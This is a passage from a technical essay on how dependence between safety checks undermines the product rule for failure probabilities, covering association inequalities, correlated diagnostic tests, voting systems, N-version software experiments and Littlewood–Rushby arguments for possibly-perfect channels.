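Statisticians call a set of checks positively orthant dependent if both inequalities are true for the whole set and for every smaller group within it. The inequalities are equivalent for two checks but are separate conditions for three or more. In the example where exactly two checks hold or none does, the first is true and the second is false.

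This definition only restates what the assessor wants to know. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, give a stronger condition that is often easier to establish. Let Xᵢ be 1 if check i holds and 0 if it fails. The checks are associated if

Cov(F(X₁, …, Xₙ), G(X₁, …, Xₙ)) ≥ 0

for every pair of functions F and G that never decrease when a failed check is replaced by a working one. F could be the number of checks that hold, for instance, and G could be 1 if the first two hold and 0 otherwise.

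To derive the product inequalities, let F be 1 if the first check holds, and let G be 1 if all the others hold. Association then implies that P(all hold) is at least P(first holds) × P(all others hold). Repeating this step for the remaining checks gives the inequality for the full product. The failures of associated checks are also associated, so the same argument gives the inequality for P(all fail). For two checks, Esary and colleagues show that a non-negative covariance is enough for association.

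Esary and colleagues derived rules for showing that variables are associated without testing every pair of functions F and G, which would be impossible. Their journal paper, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967), extends these rules beyond variables with finitely many values. Independent variables are associated. Any subset of an associated set is associated, and so is the union of two associated sets that are independent of each other. Non-decreasing functions of associated variables are also associated.

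An engineer can use the last rule to find the direction of the dependence from a wiring diagram. Suppose two shutdown channels share a power supply and a temperature sensor but otherwise have separate parts. If the parts fail independently, and repairing a part never causes a channel to fail, then each channel's state is a non-decreasing function of the states of the parts. The channels are therefore associated, however complicated the wiring is, and the product rule cannot overstate the probability that both fail. This argument does not apply if some part helps one channel and harms the other, such as a fan that cools one channel's electronics but blows dust into the other's.

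### Checks that get worse together

The product inequalities also hold if the checks' failures are independent given a composite quantity Z, Z is a single number, and no check's failure probability falls as Z rises. Storm severity might be such a quantity. *A Test to Distinguish Monotone Homogeneity from Monotone Multifactor Models* (Ellis and Sijtsma, 2023) describes the corresponding conditions in psychological testing, where Z is an ability and the chance of answering each question correctly rises with it.

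The proof uses an inequality due to Chebyshev. Let f and g be two functions that never decrease, and let Z′ be a second value drawn independently from the same distribution as Z. If Z is larger than Z′, neither f(Z) − f(Z′) nor g(Z) − g(Z′) can be negative. If Z is smaller, neither can be positive. Their product is therefore never negative, and neither is its average:

E[(f(Z) − f(Z′)) × (g(Z) − g(Z′))] = 2E[f(Z)g(Z)] − 2E[f(Z)]E[g(Z)] ≥ 0

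So E[f(Z)g(Z)] ≥ E[f(Z)] × E[g(Z)].

By the averaging formula, the probability that all the checks fail is E[p₁(Z) × … × pₙ(Z)]. Take f to be p₁ and g to be the product of the other failure probabilities, which never decreases because none of its factors does. Chebyshev's inequality then gives

E[p₁(Z) × … × pₙ(Z)] ≥ E[p₁(Z)] × E[p₂(Z) × … × pₙ(Z)]

Repeating the step separates out p₂, then p₃, until only the product of the marginal probabilities remains. For the probability that all the checks hold, the functions are 1 − pᵢ(Z). These are all nonincreasing in Z, and Chebyshev's inequality applies to such functions too.

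Unlike the result for interchangeable checks, this one allows the checks to differ. A pressure sensor and a human inspector may have very different failure probabilities, and storms may affect only one of them, as long as neither gets better as storms get worse. If one check does badly in heat and another in cold, the condition does not hold and the covariance can be negative.

Z does not always have to be a single number. If the checks get worse with both storm severity and staff fatigue, and these two are independent, both product inequalities still follow from the rules for association. The inequalities can reverse if the influences tend to exclude each other. For example, strong wind disperses fog, so a check that fails in wind and a check that fails in fog may seldom fail together.

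Conditional independence can also fail when checks draw on a fixed supply, so that one check's failure makes another's less likely. Suppose a batch of ten valves contains exactly two defective ones, and a plant installs two valves from it at random. The probability that both are defective is 2/10 × 1/9 ≈ 0.022, while the product rule gives 0.04. The probability that both are sound is 0.622, while the product rule gives 0.64. The product rule therefore overstates the risk if one working valve is enough and understates it if both must work. Joag-Dev and Proschan's *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* studies this kind of negative dependence and includes sampling without replacement among its applications.

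The claim that checks are independent given some underlying factor can be tested only if the factor is restricted, for example to a single number that affects every check in the same direction. Holland and Rosenbaum (1986), in *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models*, prove that under this restriction the dependence between checks must be non-negative, both overall and within any group of occasions selected by the results of other checks. An engineer with ten checks could take all the occasions on which exactly three of the first eight failed and compute the covariance between the last two. A clearly negative value would refute the model. Rosenbaum had earlier proposed tests of this kind for exam questions.

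Positive correlations alone are weak evidence for a single factor because, as Ellis and Sijtsma show, several independent factors can also produce them. Selecting occasions by the results of the other checks can help distinguish the two cases. Suppose half the checks depend on the weather and half on staff fatigue. Among occasions with the same total number of failures, worse weather tends to go with less fatigue, so checks that depend on weather become negatively correlated with checks that depend on fatigue. Such a negative correlation would count against a single factor, but it would not show that the product rule errs in the other direction, since checks driven by several independent factors can still be associated.

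### Voting and mixed structures

Positive dependence does not have a fixed effect in every structure. In two-of-three voting, the system fails if at least two of its three checks fail. If the checks are independent and each fails with probability f, the system fails with probability 3f²(1 − f) + f³, or 3f² − 2f³. If they always fail together, the system fails with probability f, as a single check would:

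| Failure probability of each check | System failure if independent | System failure if fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.6 |

Voting among independent checks is more accurate than a single check if each is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is wrong more than half the time. If the checks are fully dependent, voting performs the same as a single check, which removes both the benefit in the first row of the table and the harm in the second.

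Partial dependence is less predictable. Suppose that the three checks are interchangeable and fail independently given θ, their common failure probability on a particular occasion, and let m be the average of θ. The true failure probability of the system minus the product rule's figure is then

E[(θ − m)² × (3 − 4m − 2θ)]

The squared factor is never negative. If m is at most 0.25, the other factor cannot be negative either, because θ is at most 1. So for checks that fail no more than a quarter of the time, variation in θ cannot make the voting system safer than the product rule predicts. When m is between 0.25 and 0.5, the product rule can either understate or overstate the risk. With m = 0.4, it gives a failure probability of 0.352, which is too low under full dependence, where the probability is 0.4. But the same figure is too high if θ is 1 on a tenth of occasions and 1/3 on the rest,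 because the average is still 0.4 and the system fails with probability 0.333.

This limit of a quarter relies on the checks being independent given θ. Suppose a plant allows maintenance on only one check at a time. Each check is out of service on 8% of occasions while the other two work, and a shared fault disables all three on another 2%, so each check fails on 10% of occasions. All three hold with probability 0.74, compared with a product of 0.729, and all three fail with probability 0.02, compared with 0.001, so both product inequalities are true. But the voting system fails on only 2% of occasions, while the product rule gives 2.8%, so the rule is conservative here even though the dependence is positive and failures are fairly rare.

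Bhardwaj and colleagues also stress that marginal probabilities and pairwise correlations do not determine the risk of a voting system. In their example, three AI agents each fail with probability 0.39. The system fails with probability 0.338 if the agents fail independently, and about 0.37 under one joint distribution with positive dependence. They present the second figure as an illustration, not a bound.

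The same ambiguity arises in safety arguments that nest one structure inside another. The plant described earlier has two shutdown channels, each relying on three assumptions that are each false with probability 0.001. If all six assumptions are independent, the probability that both channels fail is about 0.000009. If the three assumptions within each channel are always false together, but the channels are independent, the probability is 0.000001. If instead only the two sensor assumptions are always false together, because both channels use the same faulty design, it is slightly more than 0.001. The dependence is positive in both cases, but the original estimate is nine times too high in the first and more than a hundred times too low in the second.

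Esary and colleagues show how to combine components in such systems without overstating their reliability. A minimal cut is a set of components whose joint failure brings down the system, and which contains no smaller set that would do so. In two-of-three voting, the minimal cuts are the three pairs. The system works exactly when every minimal cut contains a working component, so one working component is enough within a cut, but all the cuts must hold. If the components are associated, the probability that the system works is at least the product of the probabilities that each cut holds. The assessor can therefore multiply across the cuts, but has to use the true joint failure probability within each one.

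For three independent checks that each fail with probability 0.1, this method gives a system failure probability of 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 0.030, close to the true 0.028. If the three always fail together, it gives 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27, while the true value is 0.1. This is still conservative but much less accurate. Esary and colleagues point out that the bound can be poor when components may fail simultaneously.

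### Passed tests as evidence

Assessors also multiply probabilities when they draw conclusions from test results. Here the quantity to condition on is the true state of the system, which the tests are supposed to reveal. Suppose an assessor thinks that a system is unsafe with probability 0.2. A test passes an unsafe system with probability 0.1 and a safe one with probability 0.95. If two such tests are independent given the true state, and the system passes both, Bayes' rule gives

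P(unsafe given two passes) = (0.2 × 0.1²) / (0.2 × 0.1² + 0.8 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.003

Now suppose that any unsafe system that passes one test also passes the other. The probability that an unsafe system passes both is then 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the probability that the system is unsafe after two passes is about 0.027. The assessor who assumed independence would understate the remaining risk by a factor of nearly ten.

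After a single pass, the probability that the system is unsafe would have been 0.026. The second pass raises it slightly because an unsafe system that passes the first test is certain to pass the second, whereas a safe system passes the second with a probability of only 0.95.

Dependence between the test results for safe systems has the opposite effect. If the two results always coincide for safe systems but are independent for unsafe ones, a safe system passes both tests with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9025, and the risk after two passes falls slightly, from 0.28% to 0.26%. Whether multiplying overstates or understates the risk thus depends on the covariance of the results for unsafe systems and on that for safe ones. When safe systems nearly always pass, their covariance can change the risk only a little.

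Medical researchers have worked on the same problem because doctors often combine several imperfect tests. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, use formulas that they credit to a 1985 paper by Vacek. For two safety tests, the formulas are:

- both pass, given unsafe: a₁ × a₂ + c
- first passes and second fails, given unsafe: a₁ × (1 − a₂) − c

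Here a₁ and a₂ are the probabilities that each test passes an unsafe system, and c is the covariance of the two results among unsafe systems. If c is not negative, it lies between 0 and min(a₁, a₂) − a₁a₂, which is 0.09 in the example. If c is half that maximum, a system that passes both tests has a 1.5% probability of being unsafe.

The minus sign in the second formula means that, under positive dependence, assuming independence is conservative when the tests disagree, whereas it is optimistic after two passes. If the system passes one test and fails the other, an assessor who assumes independence will put the probability that it is unsafe at 32%. But if the tests always err together on unsafe systems, an unsafe system never gets a split result, so this one must be safe.

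Which error multiplying understates also depends on how the tests are combined. Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000), in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*, compare two rules that vets use. In parallel interpretation, an animal counts as infected if either test is positive, so the vet misses an infection only if both tests miss it. Positive dependence among infected animals therefore makes missed infections more common than the product rule predicts. In serial interpretation, an animal counts as infected only if both tests are positive, so a false alarm requires both tests to be wrong. Positive dependence among healthy animals therefore makes false alarms more common than predicted. In both cases, the product rule understates the error that the second test was meant to prevent.

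Dendukuri and Joseph explain how two tests can be dependent even if neither influences the other. In a severe infection, a stool sample contains more parasites, which makes them easier to see under a microscope. If severity also affects a second test, the two tests will tend to miss the same mild cases. The category "infected" is then too coarse to make the tests independent, just as "bad conditions" was for the three checks.

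Dendukuri and Joseph analysed data on 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who had been tested for the parasite *Strongyloides*. A stool examination was positive for 40 people and a blood test for 125, while 35 people tested negative on both. Under conditional independence, the median estimate of the proportion infected was 0.76. Two models that allowed positive dependence gave 0.85 and 0.82. When they set the covariances to the highest possible values, the estimates rose to 0.91 and 0.95.

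The effect on people with two negative results may be larger. Using the independence model's median estimates, Bayes' rule gives such a person about a 27% chance of being infected. Using the medians from the model that gave 0.85, the chance is about 58%. Most of this increase comes from the second model's estimates of a higher infection rate and less sensitive tests, based on the same data, and less comes from the covariance itself.

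These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the proportion infected runs from 0.54 to 0.99 in the model that estimated it at 0.85. Two tests give only three independent numbers, while the model has seven unknowns, so the estimates depend heavily on what experts already believed about the tests. A larger sample would not remove that dependence.

In other medical studies, assuming conditional independence may do little harm. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports simulations in which another factor affects two tests. Ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias, even when the factor had a moderate effect on both tests. But a covariance that hardly affects estimates of how common a disease is can still matter a great deal for safety. If two tests each detect 90% of unsafe systems, a covariance of 0.005 raises the probability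 that both detect an unsafe system only from 0.81 to 0.815, but it raises the probability that both miss it from 0.01 to 0.015, a 50% increase.

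## Difficulty as the composite quantity: independently written software

The most thorough study of conditional independence between checks comes from software. A program does not wear out, so its failures come from mistakes in specifying or building it, and a second copy contains the same mistakes. Engineers who want redundancy therefore sometimes ask several teams to write the same program separately, hoping that the teams will make different mistakes and their versions will fail on different inputs. In N-version programming, a system runs all N versions on each input and takes the majority's output.

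Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe early uses of independently written software. Airbus put two separately written programs in the slat and flap controls of its A310. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals in the Gothenburg area, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Some advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than a program used alone would need to be, and one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. These uses and proposals all relied on the versions rarely failing on the same input, and nobody had run an experiment designed to test that.

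### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson recruited 27 students from graduate and final-year classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Most had only a few months' work experience in computing, though two had more than five years. Each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system, a problem that came from an aerospace company. The program reads a set of radar echoes, checks fifteen geometric conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

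Knight and Leveson revised a specification that earlier researchers had used and gave it to all the students. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered questions by email. If a question exposed a flaw in the specification, they sent the correction to everyone. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the same faults from every version.

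They then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs. Each run produced 241 results, and a version failed if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a reference program, which had itself been through several million tests. Because each input represented an unusual event, Knight and Leveson estimate that the million tests correspond to about twenty years of operation. The versions failed this many times:

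| Versions | Failures in a million tests, in order of version number |
|---|---|
| Virginia, 1–9 | 2; 0; 2,297; 0; 0; 1,149; 71; 323; 53 |
| Irvine, 10–27 | 0; 554; 427; 4; 1,368; 0; 62; 269; 115; 264; 936; 92; 9,656; 80; 260; 97; 883; 0 |

Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure probability was 0.0007, and the worst version failed on just under 1% of inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at these rates would have produced about 127 such tests.

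To test whether chance could explain the difference, Knight and Leveson calculated

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the number of tests on which at least two versions failed, n is the number of tests, and P is the probability of such a coincidence under independence. The numerator is the excess over the expected count, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level, and z was 100.51.

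The gap was wider for larger groups. Three or more versions failed together on 704 tests, while fewer than one would be expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight of the 27 versions failed.

Redundancy still helped a great deal. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that critics of N-version programming often omit this when they cite the experiment. Across all possible three-version majority systems built from the 27 programs, the average system was more than ten times as reliable as the average single version. The published counts imply about 37 failures in a million for the average system and about 700 for the average version. If the versions had failed independently, the average system would have had about one failure in a million.

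### The mistakes they shared

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults in the code. Some were slips that another programmer would be unlikely to make in the same place, such as using the wrong array index in a function call. But about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and most of these were more obscure.

One shared mistake was to compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ when a computer rounds its numbers, so four versions failed in borderline cases. Another mistake was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. The omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another because their algorithms differed, but the first version failed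 whenever the second did.

Knight and Leveson blamed the first mistake on a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second on a poor understanding of geometry, rather than blaming the specification. Similar teaching does not explain the pattern well, since the common faults all involved versions from both universities. Experience did not prevent common faults either, as the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with other programs. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

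Versions can fail together even without sharing a mistake. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. Certain inputs required difficult calculations, which different programmers got wrong in different ways.

### The criticisms and a second experiment

The reply answers Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. As Knight and Leveson quote them, the critics objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise rather than a disciplined N-version process. They said that the six-page specification left little room for diversity and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited a UCLA study in which teams wrote six versions in six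 programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson reply that their versions were at least as reliable as those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They say the 200 cases only screened programs the students had already tested, and that the specification was short because it left out algorithms, which gave the programmers more freedom. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the calculations.

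Their best argument is that the UCLA study counted identical faults, whereas a voting system breaks down when versions fail on the same input, even if their faults differ. The published UCLA results included no test of independence, so they could not contradict the result of one. Testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults in the UCLA versions, including another identical pair. One pair in five faults is a much higher rate than one in 82. This would make sense if shared mistakes are harder to find by testing, but five faults are too few to establish that.

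The critics may still be right that a stricter process would produce fewer coincident failures. Knight and Leveson say that only a controlled comparison could show this. They also accept that all the university experiments used students and small programs. They limited their original conclusion to the one problem they studied.

A later experiment, led by NASA, partly answers the objection about process. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published it as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, with Knight and Kelly among the co-authors. Teams at four universities wrote 20 versions from one specification, using a method that Knight and Leveson describe as closely related to the one at UCLA. In their reply, Knight and Leveson give figures from an earlier report on the experiment. Over 921,000 inputs, the average version failed with probability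 0.006 and the average three-version system with probability 0.0002. The researchers again rejected independence.

If a three-version system fails whenever two of its versions do, independence would give a failure probability of at most about 0.0001 here. The observed figure is therefore roughly twice what independence predicts, compared with more than thirty times in the 1986 experiment. But the individual versions here were also much less reliable, and the ratio can't be as large when failures are this common.

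### Why separate teams do not give independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how dependence can arise even if the teams work in perfect isolation. Their model has two random choices. The conditions of use determine the input x, and a development team produces one program from the population of all programs that teams might write for the specification. The difficulty of an input, θ(x), is the proportion of that population that fails on it. (Eckhardt and Lee call this the intensity of coincident errors. "Difficulty" is the later name.)

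Suppose two teams each produce a version independently. On a given input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), and one team's mistakes are no evidence about the other's, so

P(both fail on x) = θ(x)²

In operation, the input is random too. Averaging over inputs, as in the general formula for conditionally independent checks, gives E[θ(X)²]. Since the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average,

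P(both fail) = (E θ)² + Var θ

The first term is the product rule's estimate. The second term is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult. Otherwise the product rule is optimistic, as it was for the pool of interchangeable reviewers.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with a population of only four programs, here called P, Q, R and S. A team writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3:

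| Input | How often it occurs | Programs that fail | Difficulty θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | P | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.004 | Q, R | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | P, Q, R | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | S | 0.3 |

A randomly developed version fails with probability 0.0058. The product rule gives a probability of 0.000034 that two such versions both fail, but the true average is 0.0037, more than a hundred times higher.

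In the 1986 data on real programs, two versions failed together on about 13 of the million tests, averaged over all 351 pairs. Squaring the average failure probability gives only 0.5 such tests, so nearly all of the joint failure probability comes from the variance term. The average version failed on 0.07% of all inputs, but on about 1.8% of the inputs on which another version had failed.

Difficulty works well as a composite quantity because it is a single number. An input to a reactor's protection system might consist of thousands of sensor readings, but the model uses only its difficulty, θ. Among all inputs with the same difficulty t, each version fails with probability t and both fail with probability t², so the failures are independent given the difficulty alone.

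Eckhardt and Lee emphasise that low difficulty does not imply independence. In one of their hypothetical examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any version, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of the population to fail. Majority voting among five versions reduces the failure probability about a hundredfold, whereas under independence the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold. Getting the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ would take seventeen versions rather than five. If more than half of the population fails on some inputs, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on them, as with Condorcet's juries on hard problems. In another example, the failure probability is lowest with seven versions and rises again with more.

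### Methods with different weaknesses

In the Eckhardt–Lee model, both teams draw on the same population of programs. A project manager might instead require one team to use a different programming language or way of testing. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) extends the model to this case by giving each development method its own difficulty function.

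Let θA(x) be the probability that a version developed by method A fails on x, and θB(x) the same for method B. The two teams still work independently, so the probability that both versions fail on x is θA(x) × θB(x). The earlier formula for two conditionally independent checks then gives

P(both fail) = E θA × E θB + Cov(θA, θB)

If the methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance and the result is the Eckhardt–Lee formula. Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative, which happens if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

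For example, suppose there are two equally common classes of input, and the methods have opposite strengths:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| B fails | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Both fail | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The product rule gives a joint failure probability of 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.0121, three times the true figure of 0.004, because the covariance is −0.0081. The product rule is therefore conservative here, even though one working version is enough for safety. Two versions from method A would have a covariance of +0.0081 and fail together with probability 0.0202, five times as often as the mixed pair.

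Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming negative covariance for a real system. They report that Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation for Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one for an experiment in which researchers had deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues describe the second case as rather contrived. In the model, then, the product rule can be conservative for separately written software, but there is little evidence that it ever is in practice.

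A mixed pair can have an advantage even if the covariance is positive. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, neither is its average, and expanding it gives

E[θA × θB] ≤ ½ × (E[θA²] + E[θB²])

The left-hand side is the joint failure probability of a mixed pair. The right-hand side is the average of the joint failure probabilities for a pair from method A and a pair from method B. If those two probabilities are equal, mixing the methods cannot increase the joint failure probability, and it reduces it unless the methods have the same difficulty function.

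Mixing methods can increase the risk of joint failure if one method is much worse than the other. Suppose two classes of input are equally likely. Method A fails on 10% of class 1 inputs and never on class 2, while method B fails on 20% of class 1 and 90% of class 2. The covariance is strongly negative, so the product rule overstates the mixed pair's probability of joint failure, giving 0.0275 when the true figure is 0.01. But two versions from method A would fail together with probability 0.005. Negative covariance therefore makes the product rule conservative, but it does not guarantee that the mixed pair is safer than a pair from one method.

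The advantage also depends on how many versions must work. Littlewood and Miller prove that if one working version is enough and the methods are equally good, it is best to spread the versions as evenly as possible over the available methods. But with two-of-three voting, three versions from different methods can be less reliable than three from the same one.

### Testing the models' assumptions

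Both models treat each version as an independent draw from a population. Real teams might share influences that the input does not reveal. Suppose half of the textbooks contain a wrong formula. On an input that needs the formula, a team that relies on one of these books fails with probability 0.4, and other teams never fail. If two teams choose their books independently, each fails with probability 0.2, and both fail with probability 0.04, as the models require. If they always use the same book, both fail with probability 0.08, so the versions are dependent even given the input. Knight and Leveson let their students consult any source, reasoning that two companies might well use the same reference book.

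A mistake in the common specification affects every team. If the population consists of programs written to that specification, the mistake makes θ close to 1 on some inputs. The formula still holds, but two versions offer almost no protection on those inputs.

The models also assume that the teams do not influence each other. Preventing direct conversation is fairly easy, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that teams can still influence each other indirectly, as when one team finds a fault in the specification and managers send the correction to all of them. Isolation also has drawbacks. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and the company considered that communication an important defence against errors in the requirements.

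Testing can introduce dependence after the teams have written their programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the difficulty models to versions that improve through debugging, and examines a trade-off in which each version becomes more reliable but the versions may become less diverse. If every team debugs its program with the same test cases, the versions will all work on those inputs, and their remaining failures may be concentrated on the inputs the tests missed.

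Finally, the averages depend on how often each input occurs. In the two-class example, suppose a tenth of the inputs in operation belong to a third class, which the tests did not cover and on which each version independently fails half the time. Although the programs are unchanged, the joint failure probability rises from 0.004 to 0.0286. The product of the new marginals is 0.0222, so the product rule is now optimistic.

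Eckhardt and Lee also assume that successive inputs are independent of each other. This would be wrong for radar scans, because each scan is mostly identical to the one before. Littlewood and colleagues avoid the problem for a reactor's protection system by treating a whole emergency, from the first abnormal reading to the last, as one demand. Such demands may come months apart, so treating them as independent is more reasonable.

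### The pair that is actually installed

Even if all the assumptions hold, the two formulas give an average over the pairs of programs that teams might have written, whereas a plant installs one particular pair. Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, start from this distinction and propose new models meant to predict the reliability of a specific pair.

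In the population of four programs, the average joint failure probability is 0.0037, but no pair has that value. With probability 0.36, both teams produce a program that fails on inputs 3 and 4, and the pair fails with probability 0.0085. With probability 0.42, exactly one team writes program S, and the two programs never fail together. The remaining pairs have values between 0.0005 and 0.0055. An assessor who quoted 0.0037 for the installed pair would be optimistic by a factor of more than two if its joint failure probability were 0.0085, and conservative if exactly one of its programs were S.

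Knight and Leveson's versions differed in the same way. Version 12 failed on all 71 of the tests that version 7 failed, so if one correct version were enough for safety, the pair would have been no more reliable than version 7 alone. Version 22 had the most failures of the 27 versions, with 9,656, but it never failed on the same test as version 7. It would therefore have been a much better partner for version 7 than version 12, even though version 12 failed less than a twentieth as often.

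For two known programs that always give the same output for the same input, θ no longer applies, because each program either fails on an input or does not. The relevant quantity is the covariance of their failures, as for the two shutdown channels. To calculate it, the assessor would have to know which inputs make each program fail, and anyone who knew that could correct the faults.

The average can also be the wrong figure to judge a design by, because regulators usually want high confidence that a particular system meets its target. In a hypothetical case from Littlewood and colleagues, adding a second version halves the average pfd, from 0.001 to 0.0005, but reduces the pfd that assessors could claim with 99% confidence from 0.01 to 0.001. This could happen if the better versions all failed on the same few inputs, while the extra faults in the worse versions were scattered over different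 inputs.

Estimating θ for even one input requires many independently developed programs, which have been far too expensive to produce outside experiments, though that may be changing. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with generating many versions of a program, now that large language models have made writing one cheap. Researchers could use these versions to measure difficulty for programs written by those models, but human teams might find different inputs difficult, and the result would still be an average.

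Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at extremely high levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. US aviation rules, for example, in practice require critical aircraft systems to fail no more than once in 10⁹ hours. Assessors therefore need either direct evidence about the installed pair or an argument that does not depend on the pair's covariance, such as Littlewood and Rushby's argument for a channel simple enough to be "possibly perfect".

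## Reasons why conditional independence can hold, exactly or nearly

The joint failure probability of two ordinary software channels includes a covariance that an assessor usually cannot measure. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this term by asking whether one of the channels has any dangerous fault, rather than how often it fails. This lets them derive conditional independence instead of assuming it.

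### A channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby propose attaching a probability to the claim that the simpler of two systems has no design faults, and combining it with the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of the more complex one. The idea grew out of work one of them did in the early 1990s on assessing the two shutdown systems at Sizewell B. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests its own hardware and manages redundant equipment. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the target was a pfd no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software. It might therefore have no design faults, although a regulator would be unlikely to accept this as certain.

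Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. B is perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Littlewood and Rushby leave out random hardware failures, which engineers understand better. Let pA be A's pfd, and let pB be the probability that B is imperfect. If we think of B as a random draw from all the programs that a development process might produce for the same task, pB is the proportion of those programs with at least one dangerous fault.

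Suppose for now that the assessor knows pA and pB. On any demand, A either fails or works, and B is either perfect or imperfect. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

P(both fail) = P(both fail given that A fails and B is imperfect) × P(A fails and B is imperfect)

The first factor depends on whether the same demands are hard for both channels, which is exactly what the assessor does not know. Littlewood and Rushby replace it with 1, which amounts to assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. This worst-case assumption turns the equation into an upper bound:

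P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = P(A fails given that B is imperfect) × pB

Whether A fails depends on which demand arrives. Whether B is imperfect does not, because B has the same design on every demand. To someone who already knows pA, learning that B is imperfect is no evidence about whether this demand is one of those that defeat A. The conditional probability is therefore just pA, and

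P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB

The averaging formula gives the same result. The probability that B is imperfect is the same on every demand, so its covariance with A's failure probability is zero, no matter how much the latter varies.

For example, suppose that 1% of demands are hard. A fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others, so pA is 0.001. B is imperfect with probability pB = 0.01 and, if imperfect, fails on every hard demand. B's average pfd is therefore 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and multiplying the two pfds gives 10⁻⁷. But the channels fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, a hundred times as often. The product pA × pB is also 10⁻⁵, so here the bound is exact. If an imperfect B failed on only half of the demands on which A fails, the bound would be twice the true probability.

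The drawback of this independence is that it requires a larger number for B. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so pB can never be lower than B's average pfd, and in the example it is a hundred times higher.

The argument does not work for every global property. Whether B has a valid proof that it meets its specification is also the same on every demand, but B could have such a proof and still fail, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby treat the proof as evidence of perfection, not as a substitute for it.

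Littlewood and Rushby also warn that a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties it monitors. On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled, and its monitoring system received roll rates of more than 40 degrees per second. The designers had considered such values implausible, so the system treated them as a fault in an electronic data connection and reset the connection. This blanked the main instruments while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as designed, but the roll rates were real. How well a sensor reading indicates danger varies from one situation to another, so Littlewood and Rushby count it as a matter of reliability rather than perfection. The independence argument therefore does not cover it.

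### From two probabilities to three

In practice, the assessor does not know pA or pB and has to average the bound over the values they might have:

E[pA × pB] = E[pA] × E[pB] + Cov(pA, pB)

This covariance can reintroduce dependence, as with the coin of unknown bias, because a failure of A in testing may make the assessor less confident that B is perfect. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on the method, describes an assessor's beliefs about the two channels as likely to be dependent and gives misread requirements as one reason.

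Describing these beliefs fully would require a joint distribution for pA and pB. Littlewood and Rushby simplify the task by introducing a probability C that the channels have a common fault. They assume the worst about such a fault, namely that A is certain to fail and B is certain to be imperfect. If C accounts for all of the dependence, the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × PA\* × PB\*

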